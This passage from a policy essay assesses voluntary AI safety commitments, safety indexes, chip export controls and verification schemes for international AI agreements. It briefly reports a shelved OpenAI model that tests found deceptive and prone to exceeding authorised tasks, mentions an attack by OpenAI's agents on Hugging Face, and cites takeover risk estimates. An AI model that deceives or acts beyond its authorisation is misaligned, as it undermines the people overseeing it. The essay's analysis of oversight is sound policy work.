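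The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies. Several of those ten, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not frontier developers, so the 74 per cent average is the better guide to the companies that could cause a catastrophe.

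Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, none scored more than two thirds, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but that is inconsistent with its other figures.) Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. With one exception, the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. A company that scored zero for security may therefore have protected its weights without saying so. Secrecy is a less likely explanation for low scores on rewards for outsiders who find flaws, because a company has to advertise a reward for it to work. The average score for these rewards was only 34 per cent, and eight companies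 scored zero.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Half the companies made no audio or image models but could earn all four points for marking AI-made audio and images, which added 13 percentage points to a company's total. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

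The study also cannot show that the commitments changed any company's behaviour. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies that want to sell a model would do that anyway. To measure a commitment's effect, researchers would need to know what each company would have done without it, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future schemes require companies to report this.

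### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, similar to the policies some companies already had, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define when a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

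The deadline seems to have had some effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had no published framework about 16 months after the deadline. The institute was also still urging the French developer Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. The commitments contain no penalty for failing to publish a framework.

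The institute found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision whether to release a model. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its internal safety advisers. It was unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

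The institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached agreed danger levels. In the best-known case, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Such pledges were the obvious way to carry out the promise to stop, the hardest part of the Seoul commitments. A company can therefore publish a framework, as required, while backing away from the restraint it was meant to contain.

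### Nine developers compared

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine developers from A+ to F on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June.

| Developer | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
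|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F | F |

The grades in the existential safety column measure how well each developer is preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No developer earned more than a D+, although several of these companies say they intend to build such systems.

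The grades need careful interpretation as evidence about individual companies, because each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator and the institute could not check companies' claims or assess how well they protect their model weights. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the controls that suit them. Business customers can do this, but the objection doesn't address customers who want to remove the controls.

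The reviewers' leanings could explain why all the grades are low, but they are less likely to explain the large differences between companies, because the same reviewers judged every company by the same standards. On the institute's scale, where an A is worth 4, the top three companies average 2.3 and the other six average 0.75.

Two of the three Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored higher than xAI and Mistral. Reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, which xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. But none of the three Chinese developers had published a safety framework. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative, and reviewers called their reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". Developers that publish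 little may do more than outsiders can see. Still, if the institute is right, any safety these companies have achieved is better evidence of the influence of law than of the spread of voluntary practice.

### How a race to the top is supposed to work

In Amodei's race to the top, good practice spreads because rivals can use published methods and want to attract the same recruits. Customers could have a similar effect. A business that lets an AI agent send email and make payments wants the agent to follow instructions, and it will leave a supplier whose agents don't.

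Recruits and customers can reward only the safety practices they can see. A recruit can read a company's safety policy but usually can't find out how well the company protects its model weights until after taking the job. A customer will notice that a model refuses too many requests long before noticing that a foreign intelligence service could steal it. If safety practices spread because recruits and customers reward them, published policies and visible product features should spread quickly, while expensive internal precautions should spread slowly or not at all.

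Reputational pressure from an index works in the same way. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. That may be true of the five that answered, but xAI took part in earlier editions and then stopped, which suggests that a company can also respond to a bad grade by no longer participating.

### What rivals copied

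Anthropic's main evidence for a race to the top is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

However, governments were also asking for safety policies at the time. The British government asked leading developers to set them out before its AI summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit. Anthropic probably influenced the content of these documents, since the later ones also connect dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It is less clear whether its rivals would have written any without its example. The Future of Life Institute likewise links the fuller frameworks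 that five companies published more recently to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

Anthropic's other example is protection against biological misuse. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI did so in July, when it released an agent that it decided to treat as highly capable in biology. Both companies were responding to tests of their own models, so they may have reached the same conclusion separately. But Anthropic had shown that a company could release a model with such safeguards and keep its customers, which must have made the decision easier for others. The example also fits the mechanism well, because these safeguards became cheap and a company that helped someone make a biological weapon would itself suffer enormous damage.

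The record is much weaker for more demanding measures. Outsiders cannot tell whether good security has spread, and companies' disclosures up to the end of 2024 showed little sign of it. Support for a pause did spread in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. But no company offered to go first, and the institute found that each of the three would slow or pause only if several well-funded companies, in several countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

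Companies also seem to copy one another's exceptions. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both had clauses about rivals in their policies by April 2025, about six months after Anthropic widened its own exception. If a gap of a few months is evidence that companies copy good policies, it is equally good evidence that they copy escape clauses. In both cases, the companies may have been responding to the same pressures rather than copying each other.

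Military work shows a similar pattern. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. However, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract, and the money it would have brought in, because it would not allow unrestricted use, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance inside the United States.

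The index's grades show no sign that careless developers are catching up with careful ones, as they should be by now if imitation were strong. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition of the index, reported that the top performers were widening their lead. Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both December and July, Meta improved, three kept their grades and four fell. A small fall, such as OpenAI's from C+ to C, means little, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the two editions.

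### Who signs

Of the nine developers in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed all three main sets of commitments: the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a further White House accord in September 2026. xAI signed the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord. Z.ai and Mistral signed only the Seoul commitments, and Alibaba and DeepSeek signed none.

The four companies that signed every commitment average 2.07 on the index. The three that signed some (xAI, Z.ai and Mistral) average 0.62, and the two that signed none average 0.67. With so few companies, the difference between the last two figures is not meaningful, but signing at Seoul does not appear to have made the three any safer. The four that signed everything may already have been more careful, or may have signed because they were large American companies that the White House could easily invite.

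One careless developer can account for most of the risk of a catastrophe, so a scheme could have excellent average compliance and still hardly reduce the danger if that developer stays out. Mistral and the three Chinese developers also release open-weight models, so their decisions affect more than their own customers.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest American scheme at least includes one of the developers with failing grades. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* after a meeting with President Trump. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

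Under the accord, each company is to have four layers of oversight: internal controls over its models, an internal safety team, an independent committee to review its compliance, and an outside evaluator. The companies had no deadlines at first, but they agreed on some with the government's AI task force on 3 December. The safety teams and outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the controls and review committees by 31 January 2027, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

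LaCasse calls these deadlines binding, but a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord itself nonbinding. Nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. An industry scheme without penalties lets careless members benefit from the reputation that careful members have earned, a problem also seen in the chemical industry's safety programme.

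Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them and let the public check the results. The accord does better than the 2023 commitments on the first two points. It sets a clear test, whether a company has an outside evaluator on 31 December, and most of the signatories build frontier models, although Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Public checking is more doubtful, because outsiders will probably be able to learn whether a company has hired an evaluator but will learn little about the company's safety unless the evaluator can publish its findings.

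The government might use the information even if the public never sees it. At its first meeting in October, the task force commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of models. It also assigned the official Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If evaluators' findings reach the task force, they could help it decide whether stronger measures are needed.

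xAI will be the most informative case. In July the institute's index reported no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, and the accord gives it until the end of December to have one. If xAI builds a capable team and gives it real authority, a voluntary scheme will have improved one of the weakest frontier developers, which neither reputation nor the Seoul commitments had managed. If it merely appoints some people to meet the deadline, the accord will have produced the sort of compliance that earns a point on a scorecard. Even full compliance would not slow the race, if Gan's prediction is right.

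### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 King Charles presented ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. They came out of a meeting he held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, followed by confidential talks run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions. The principles include making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", sharing its benefits and burdens fairly, and treating prudence in developing the most advanced AI as common sense, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

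It is not entirely clear what the companies agreed to. LaCasse describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists most of the same companies only as participants, and says the principles do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's founder, welcomed the principles for looking beyond regulation to questions about values and international cooperation.

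Wang and colleagues scored compliance with the 2023 commitments, but no researcher could do the same for these principles because they don't define prudence. Prudence at the frontier might mean a two-year pause or one more round of tests, and every company can sincerely believe that it is already being prudent. The principles may still be useful as a public standard that journalists and employees can quote back at a company. They also show how easily a voluntary agreement gains support when it has no specific requirements. George Osborne of OpenAI said at the launch that developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". That would be a demanding rule, but no one has defined it.

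### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

Companies can also do better than they have promised. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

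OpenAI temporarily withheld a model it had already paid to develop, even though its rivals were still releasing theirs and no American law prevented the launch. Withholding a whole product, even for a time, is more impressive than adding a new safeguard against weapons. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

One decision is limited evidence of how AI developers will behave. OpenAI's commercial interest partly aligned with safety, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, particularly for a company that sells agents with access to people's accounts. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The wait was short, too, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which Mowshowitz noted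 in *AI #195* (2026).

Outsiders don't know exactly which tests the model failed or how close it came to passing, so they can't tell whether OpenAI would again shelve a model if it failed by less, or if shelving it meant losing the company's place at the frontier. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. It seems to have decided well in this case, and an advocate of developer practices can fairly point out that a regulator without access to the model might not have noticed any problem.

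### Speed and flexibility

Defenders of voluntary commitments usually respond to such a record by arguing that law would be slower and clumsier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal without concentrating on avoiding lawsuits. These measures can also apply across countries with very different legal systems. Chinese, French and American companies signed the Seoul commitments without anyone negotiating a treaty.

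Voluntary commitments can take effect faster than laws. The accord's signatories agreed to have outside evaluators about three months after signing. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but those audits do not start until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Hiring an evaluator is a much smaller step than completing an audit, but several generations of models can appear during a delay of well over a year.

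Voluntary commitments can outlast official rules. President Trump's administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments companies had made to the Biden White House. However, the companies may no longer have felt bound by them.

The same flexibility lets companies weaken their commitments quickly. Anthropic could correct an impractical testing schedule without waiting for a legislature, and it could drop its commitment to pause just as easily. A legislature would usually have to weaken a law in public, after a debate in which the law's supporters could take part. This slower process is a serious problem when a rule turns out to be wrong, but it also makes it harder for companies to escape a rule when complying becomes expensive.

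Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work better, because nearly all of these policies are new. Companies scored 53 per cent for compliance with voluntary commitments, but they do not obey every law either, and no one has scored their compliance with AI laws in the same way. The claim that voluntary practice is good enough because law would work worse is therefore untested, as is the claim that law would work better.

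Speed also helps only with measures that a company is willing to take alone. Wang and colleagues expect voluntary schemes to work least well for measures that need coordinated action, because even a well-meaning company cannot reorganise a whole market. Slowing a race is one such measure. The companies that signed in 2023 seem to have understood that their promises were temporary, since they said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

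## Whether rules that cannot be enforced everywhere can still work

Any regulations that replace developers' promises will have gaps. Some states will refuse to join, some developers will cheat, and people will keep the models they have already downloaded. Few advocates of common rules deny this, but they argue that a rule can be worth having even if nobody can enforce it everywhere. No government catches every tax evader, yet taxes still fund most of what governments do. Gaps in enforcement would make a rule not worth having only if the people it missed could do about as much harm by themselves as everyone could do without the rule.

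Rules that cannot be enforced everywhere could sometimes still work, depending on which developers they miss. In the earlier example of four careful developers and a careless fifth, a rule could still cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 23 to 5 per cent if it missed only a careful developer, but it would change nothing if it missed the careless one.

### Whom a rule has to reach

A rule meant to stop frontier systems from escaping their developers' control has to cover everyone who can build one, which is currently a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China. A rule meant to ease the pressure to race can cover even fewer, because a developer two years behind gives the leaders little reason to hurry. A security rule meant to prevent theft has to cover a wider group that includes everyone who holds a copy of a dangerous model's weights, even cloud companies that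 run the model for customers.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because no state could police everyone who downloads one. A rule would have to apply before publication to every developer able to build a dangerous model, and falling costs are increasing the number of such developers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the small model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers chose their training data more carefully.

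The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag behind the frontier is a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at about four to eight months. On either estimate, an ability that only frontier developers have today could be free to download within a year. A rule that left out China would therefore do little to prevent misuse, even if it made the most advanced American systems much safer.

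A rule that covered both countries would last longer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, so they consider that delay too short. They want the two powers to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions if those offers fail. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals also started with only some states.

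### How a partial rule could do harm

A rule with gaps might be worse than no rule. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued this against a proposed moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best. Belrose doubted that a moratorium could ever be global, because each country would gain so much by refusing to sign, or by signing and carrying on in secret. If only some Western countries paused, Belrose expected several things to follow:

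- Illegal laboratories would operate inside those countries and train their models on rented hardware abroad.
- The least cautious researchers would go to work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps without leaving home.
- Other governments would invest heavily in the hope of leaping ahead.
- Companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.
- The pause would have to end when the others caught up, whether or not anyone had made AI safer by then.

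Meanwhile, the careful researchers could test their ideas only on old models. Belrose thinks alignment advances mainly by trial and correction on the latest systems, and that the field achieved little before it had capable models to study.

Belrose also expected trouble when the pause ended, because chips would have kept improving in the meantime. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers could then use all the extra computing power at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its faults. This build-up of unused computing power is known as a hardware overhang.

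Better enforcement would not satisfy Belrose, who believes that any authority strong enough to impose a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny. That risk is a reason to limit a treaty body's powers, but it is a weaker objection to a treaty that counts chips in large data centres than to one that polices all AI research.

The British policy institute Chatham House gives political reasons to expect gaps. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller countries mostly want access to the technology and are wary of strict rules that might take that access away. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction more damaging than cooperation.

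Leakage reduces the benefit of a rule, but it takes a lot of leakage for the rule to do net harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule stops ten risky projects and three new ones start elsewhere. If each new project is as dangerous as each old one, the rule removes 70 per cent of the danger. If the new ones are twice as dangerous, because careless people run them, it removes 40 per cent. The rule does net harm only if they are more than about 3.3 times as dangerous.

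Pacing also avoids part of Belrose's objection, because developers who advance at half speed still produce new models for alignment researchers to study. The break-ins of 2026 support Belrose's view that researchers learn from stronger systems, since nobody had found these problems in GPT-4. The break-ins also suggest that researchers need more time to learn from each system.

### Where the computing capacity is

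Frontier training is much harder to move abroad than a researcher with a laptop, because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, wired together and supplied with enormous amounts of power. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

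Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. With the cooperation of these five American companies and TSMC, a regulator could learn where most AI chips are and where nearly all the new ones are going. The remaining 29 per cent is still about five million H100-equivalents, far too many to ignore.

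A rule that covered only the best-known laboratories would miss much of the computing power used for AI, because other organisations probably use most AI chips, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains. The rule would also have to bind data centre owners, or a developer it didn't cover could rent chips from them.

Three estimates all put China far behind the United States in AI computing power, but they differ on the size of the gap. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gave the United States about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025 and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Freedom Frequency puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. The estimates have different dates and probably use different methods.

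China cannot quickly make up the difference at home. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, Huawei's chips would have roughly 1/25 of the computing power of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China and Chinese versions probably won't be ready before then.

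In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as many.

### Leakage through rented chips

Belrose's prediction about rented hardware has come true in a slightly different setting. American export controls kept the best Nvidia chips out of China, so Chinese companies used them remotely in other countries' data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this foreign capacity at one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

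In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule intended to stop companies from getting round American chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempts many American-owned buyers.

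"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a performance measure on which one H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. An H100 in a well-run cluster performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, 760 of them would finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in five to six weeks, but a run of 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's order required reports, would take more than ten years. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough for research and small models, but not to train a frontier model. It also can't easily combine several small rentals, because the rule counts linked data centres as one.

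The rule has weak points. It applies only to suppliers who know who the customer is. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and those that don't may "face future export restrictions". That threat works only on owners who want more American chips. The rule also removed the legal category under which the United States had planned to control exports of model weights.

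It is too early to measure the effect, but Chinese developers seem to expect one. Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases and thinks this could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These controls are one country's policy and don't require anyone to make AI safer, but they show that a state with a hold on the chip supply can restrict AI development far beyond its borders. However, the leak took years to close, and Chinese companies trained many models in the meantime.

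### How long a partial slowdown could last

A simple calculation shows how much chip limits matter. Suppose an uncovered developer is nine months behind and keeps its normal pace, while the covered developers halve theirs. The gap closes by half a month each month, so the uncovered developer catches up after 18 months. In that time the covered developers make nine months' normal progress, which gives them nine extra months for safety work.

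If a chip shortage cuts the follower's pace to 60 per cent of normal, the gap closes by only a tenth of a month each month, and catching up takes 90 months. The leaders gain 45 months for safety work. In general, the follower catches up after L/(u − c) months, where L is the lead in months, u is the uncovered developer's pace and c is the covered developers' pace, both as fractions of normal.

| Covered developers' pace | Uncovered developer's pace | Time to catch up | Extra time for safety |
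|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 18 months | 9 months |
| 0% | 100% | 9 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 70% | 45 months | 22.5 months |
| 50% | 60% | 90 months | 45 months |
| 0% | 60% | 15 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 50% | never | no limit |

If the follower is moving at full speed, the leaders gain nine months whether they halve their pace or stop altogether. Either way they use up their lead, and their pace affects only how quickly. If the follower is short of chips, a moderate slowdown gains three times as much time as a complete stop, because the leaders still pull away from a rival that can barely keep up. This favours slowing down over stopping wherever some developers stay outside the rule.

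The leaders' gain halves if the follower's pace is 70 per cent instead of 60, but nobody has measured how much a given shortage of chips slows a developer. Moonshot's forecast would correspond to a pace of about 50 per cent if each release improved on the last by as much as before, but a company that releases less often may improve more each time.

The results depend just as much on other assumptions. A nine-month lead is at the top of current estimates, and a four-month lead would shrink all the times in the table by more than half. The 90-month case also requires chip limits to hold until the middle of 2034, well beyond the period that Somala and Bye forecast. The calculation also assumes steady progress, although AI that automates AI research could speed it up abruptly. Parrack argues that this would help the side with more chips, because it could run more AI researchers and more experiments.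 Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing while the United States could not. If four American developers split a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing as a single Chinese project.

The time a follower needs to catch up also differs from the time it needs to become dangerous. Suppose that a catastrophe becomes possible at a level the leaders would normally reach in 12 months. If they halve their pace and the follower does not, the follower gets there first, after 21 months. The danger arrives nine months later, but the first developer to reach it is now one that no rule covers, which is the outcome Belrose feared. If limits on chips hold the follower to 60 per cent of its normal pace, the leaders get there first, after 24 months, and the follower after 35. A partial rule without chip limits therefore delays the danger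 briefly but gives the lead to a developer that may be less careful, unless the leaders speed up again before the follower overtakes them.

### Rivals that copy the leaders

The follower's progress depends partly on the leaders, which the calculation so far has left out. Chinese developers learn from American publications and train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, their rivals would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, although the present lead is only four to eight months.

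The estimate implies that roughly half of China's progress comes from copying, because closing a six-month gap in twelve months means moving at half the normal pace. If that half shrinks in proportion to the leaders' pace, leaders who slow to 50 per cent of their normal pace also slow China to 75 per cent of its own. With a nine-month lead, China needs 36 months to catch up, and the leaders gain 18 months instead of nine.

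This is probably too optimistic in the short run, because a follower nine months behind could still copy nine months of the leaders' earlier work. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain only about six months. But there is some evidence for the basic claim. Z.ai delayed its next flagship model, which it had planned to release in November 2026, and one source told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

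Those safeguards are safety practices that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in their own interest. They also protect the export controls, since a developer that can distil a good model needs less computing power to match it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip restrictions. In this case the rule and the practice are complements, because chip restrictions work better when companies guard their models well, and a company's lead is more secure when its rivals are short of chips.

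Security against theft matters even more. The AI Futures Project argues that because American companies cannot yet keep out the most capable state hackers, China might obtain each advance soon after the United States does if the companies race ahead. It argues that slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead.

The project thinks the American government could impose pacing on domestic companies now, with hardly any preparation. One of its proposals would make them use at least 70 per cent of their computing for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research, most of it published. Publication would mean auditors need not decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share to improve its products would be giving the results to its competitors. In an illustrative case, the project suggests that American regulation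 alone could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent while keeping the country ahead of China. The project expects domestic pacing to gain about a year at most, and an international agreement to gain years or possibly decades.

### Checking from outside: power and buildings

An international agreement needs verification that works between states that distrust each other. Proposals differ in how intrusive inspections would be. More intrusive inspections allow finer control, but they also expose more secrets and make states less willing to sign.

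The least intrusive proposal, from Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, is for the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Verification would follow the model of nuclear inspections, with advanced chips in place of nuclear material. States would declare their large data centres, an international body would account for the chips, and inspectors would visit declared sites regularly and suspicious ones at short notice. Because the cap applies to hardware, it would also limit the overhang that worried Belrose.

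Cottier and Bye's work on Horinger is a good test of how much outsiders can learn without access. They used commercial satellite images to count the rooftop cooling units and work out how much heat the units could remove. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. Blurred fan blades helped them tell which buildings were running. They could not see the chips, so they inferred them from Huawei's sales. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

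Satellites can therefore find a large data centre fairly reliably but measure it only to within a factor of about four. They can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a cap on gigawatts wouldn't distinguish between these uses either. A cap would also affect the two sides unequally, because Huawei's chips do less work with the same power and China's advantage lies in its abundant energy. China might want a larger allowance to compensate.

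### Checking the chips

Scher and colleagues propose much closer control. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Verification would proceed in stages.

1. Intelligence agencies and police in the member states find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections.
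2. The coalition tracks each new chip from the factory, which is feasible because so few factories make them.
3. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
4. Inspectors stay at those facilities and check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips would later do some of this work.

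The limit of 16 chips is low enough to make secretly training a prohibited model very slow. At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden group of 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations, enough for a minor model, in about 18 days, but would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ needed for a prohibited one. A hundred hidden groups could reach 10²⁴ in 18 days if they could work together over the internet without losing speed, so monitors would also have to watch for groups coordinating in this way.

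The first stage is a serious difficulty because companies have already sold millions of chips without such tracking. The AI Futures Project calls the chips outside an agreement "dark compute" and wants governments to start limiting it now. It also warns that states can do things companies can't, such as tampering with equipment in their own data centres or with the supply of that equipment. Software checks that would be good enough for an American company may not be enough for China or the United States, and researchers still have to develop some of the hardware that would replace those checks. If the two countries signed an agreement before that hardware was ready, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

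The weakest part of the MIRI proposal is its attempt to control research. Better methods let developers train a given model with less computing, so a fixed computing threshold gradually permits more dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. But such research is harder to detect than a large data centre, and states would have to rely on interviews, informers and surveillance to find it. Belrose's fear of oppressive enforcement seems most reasonable here. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more.

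The agreement also demands a lot, because it would forbid developers to train models with as much computation as was used for some that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### Checking the models

Conditional treaties like the one Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose would permit more useful AI than MIRI's plan, because they would let development continue as long as developers satisfied auditors.

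Such rules are limited by what an audit can establish. Treaty auditors would face the same problem as Anthropic, whose quick tests of biological knowledge did not show whether the risk was low or high. Small changes in how testers word their questions can also change the results, as Scholefield and colleagues explain. An AI safety institute that wanted to stop a valuable training run would have to defend its decision with this kind of evidence, probably against a powerful government.

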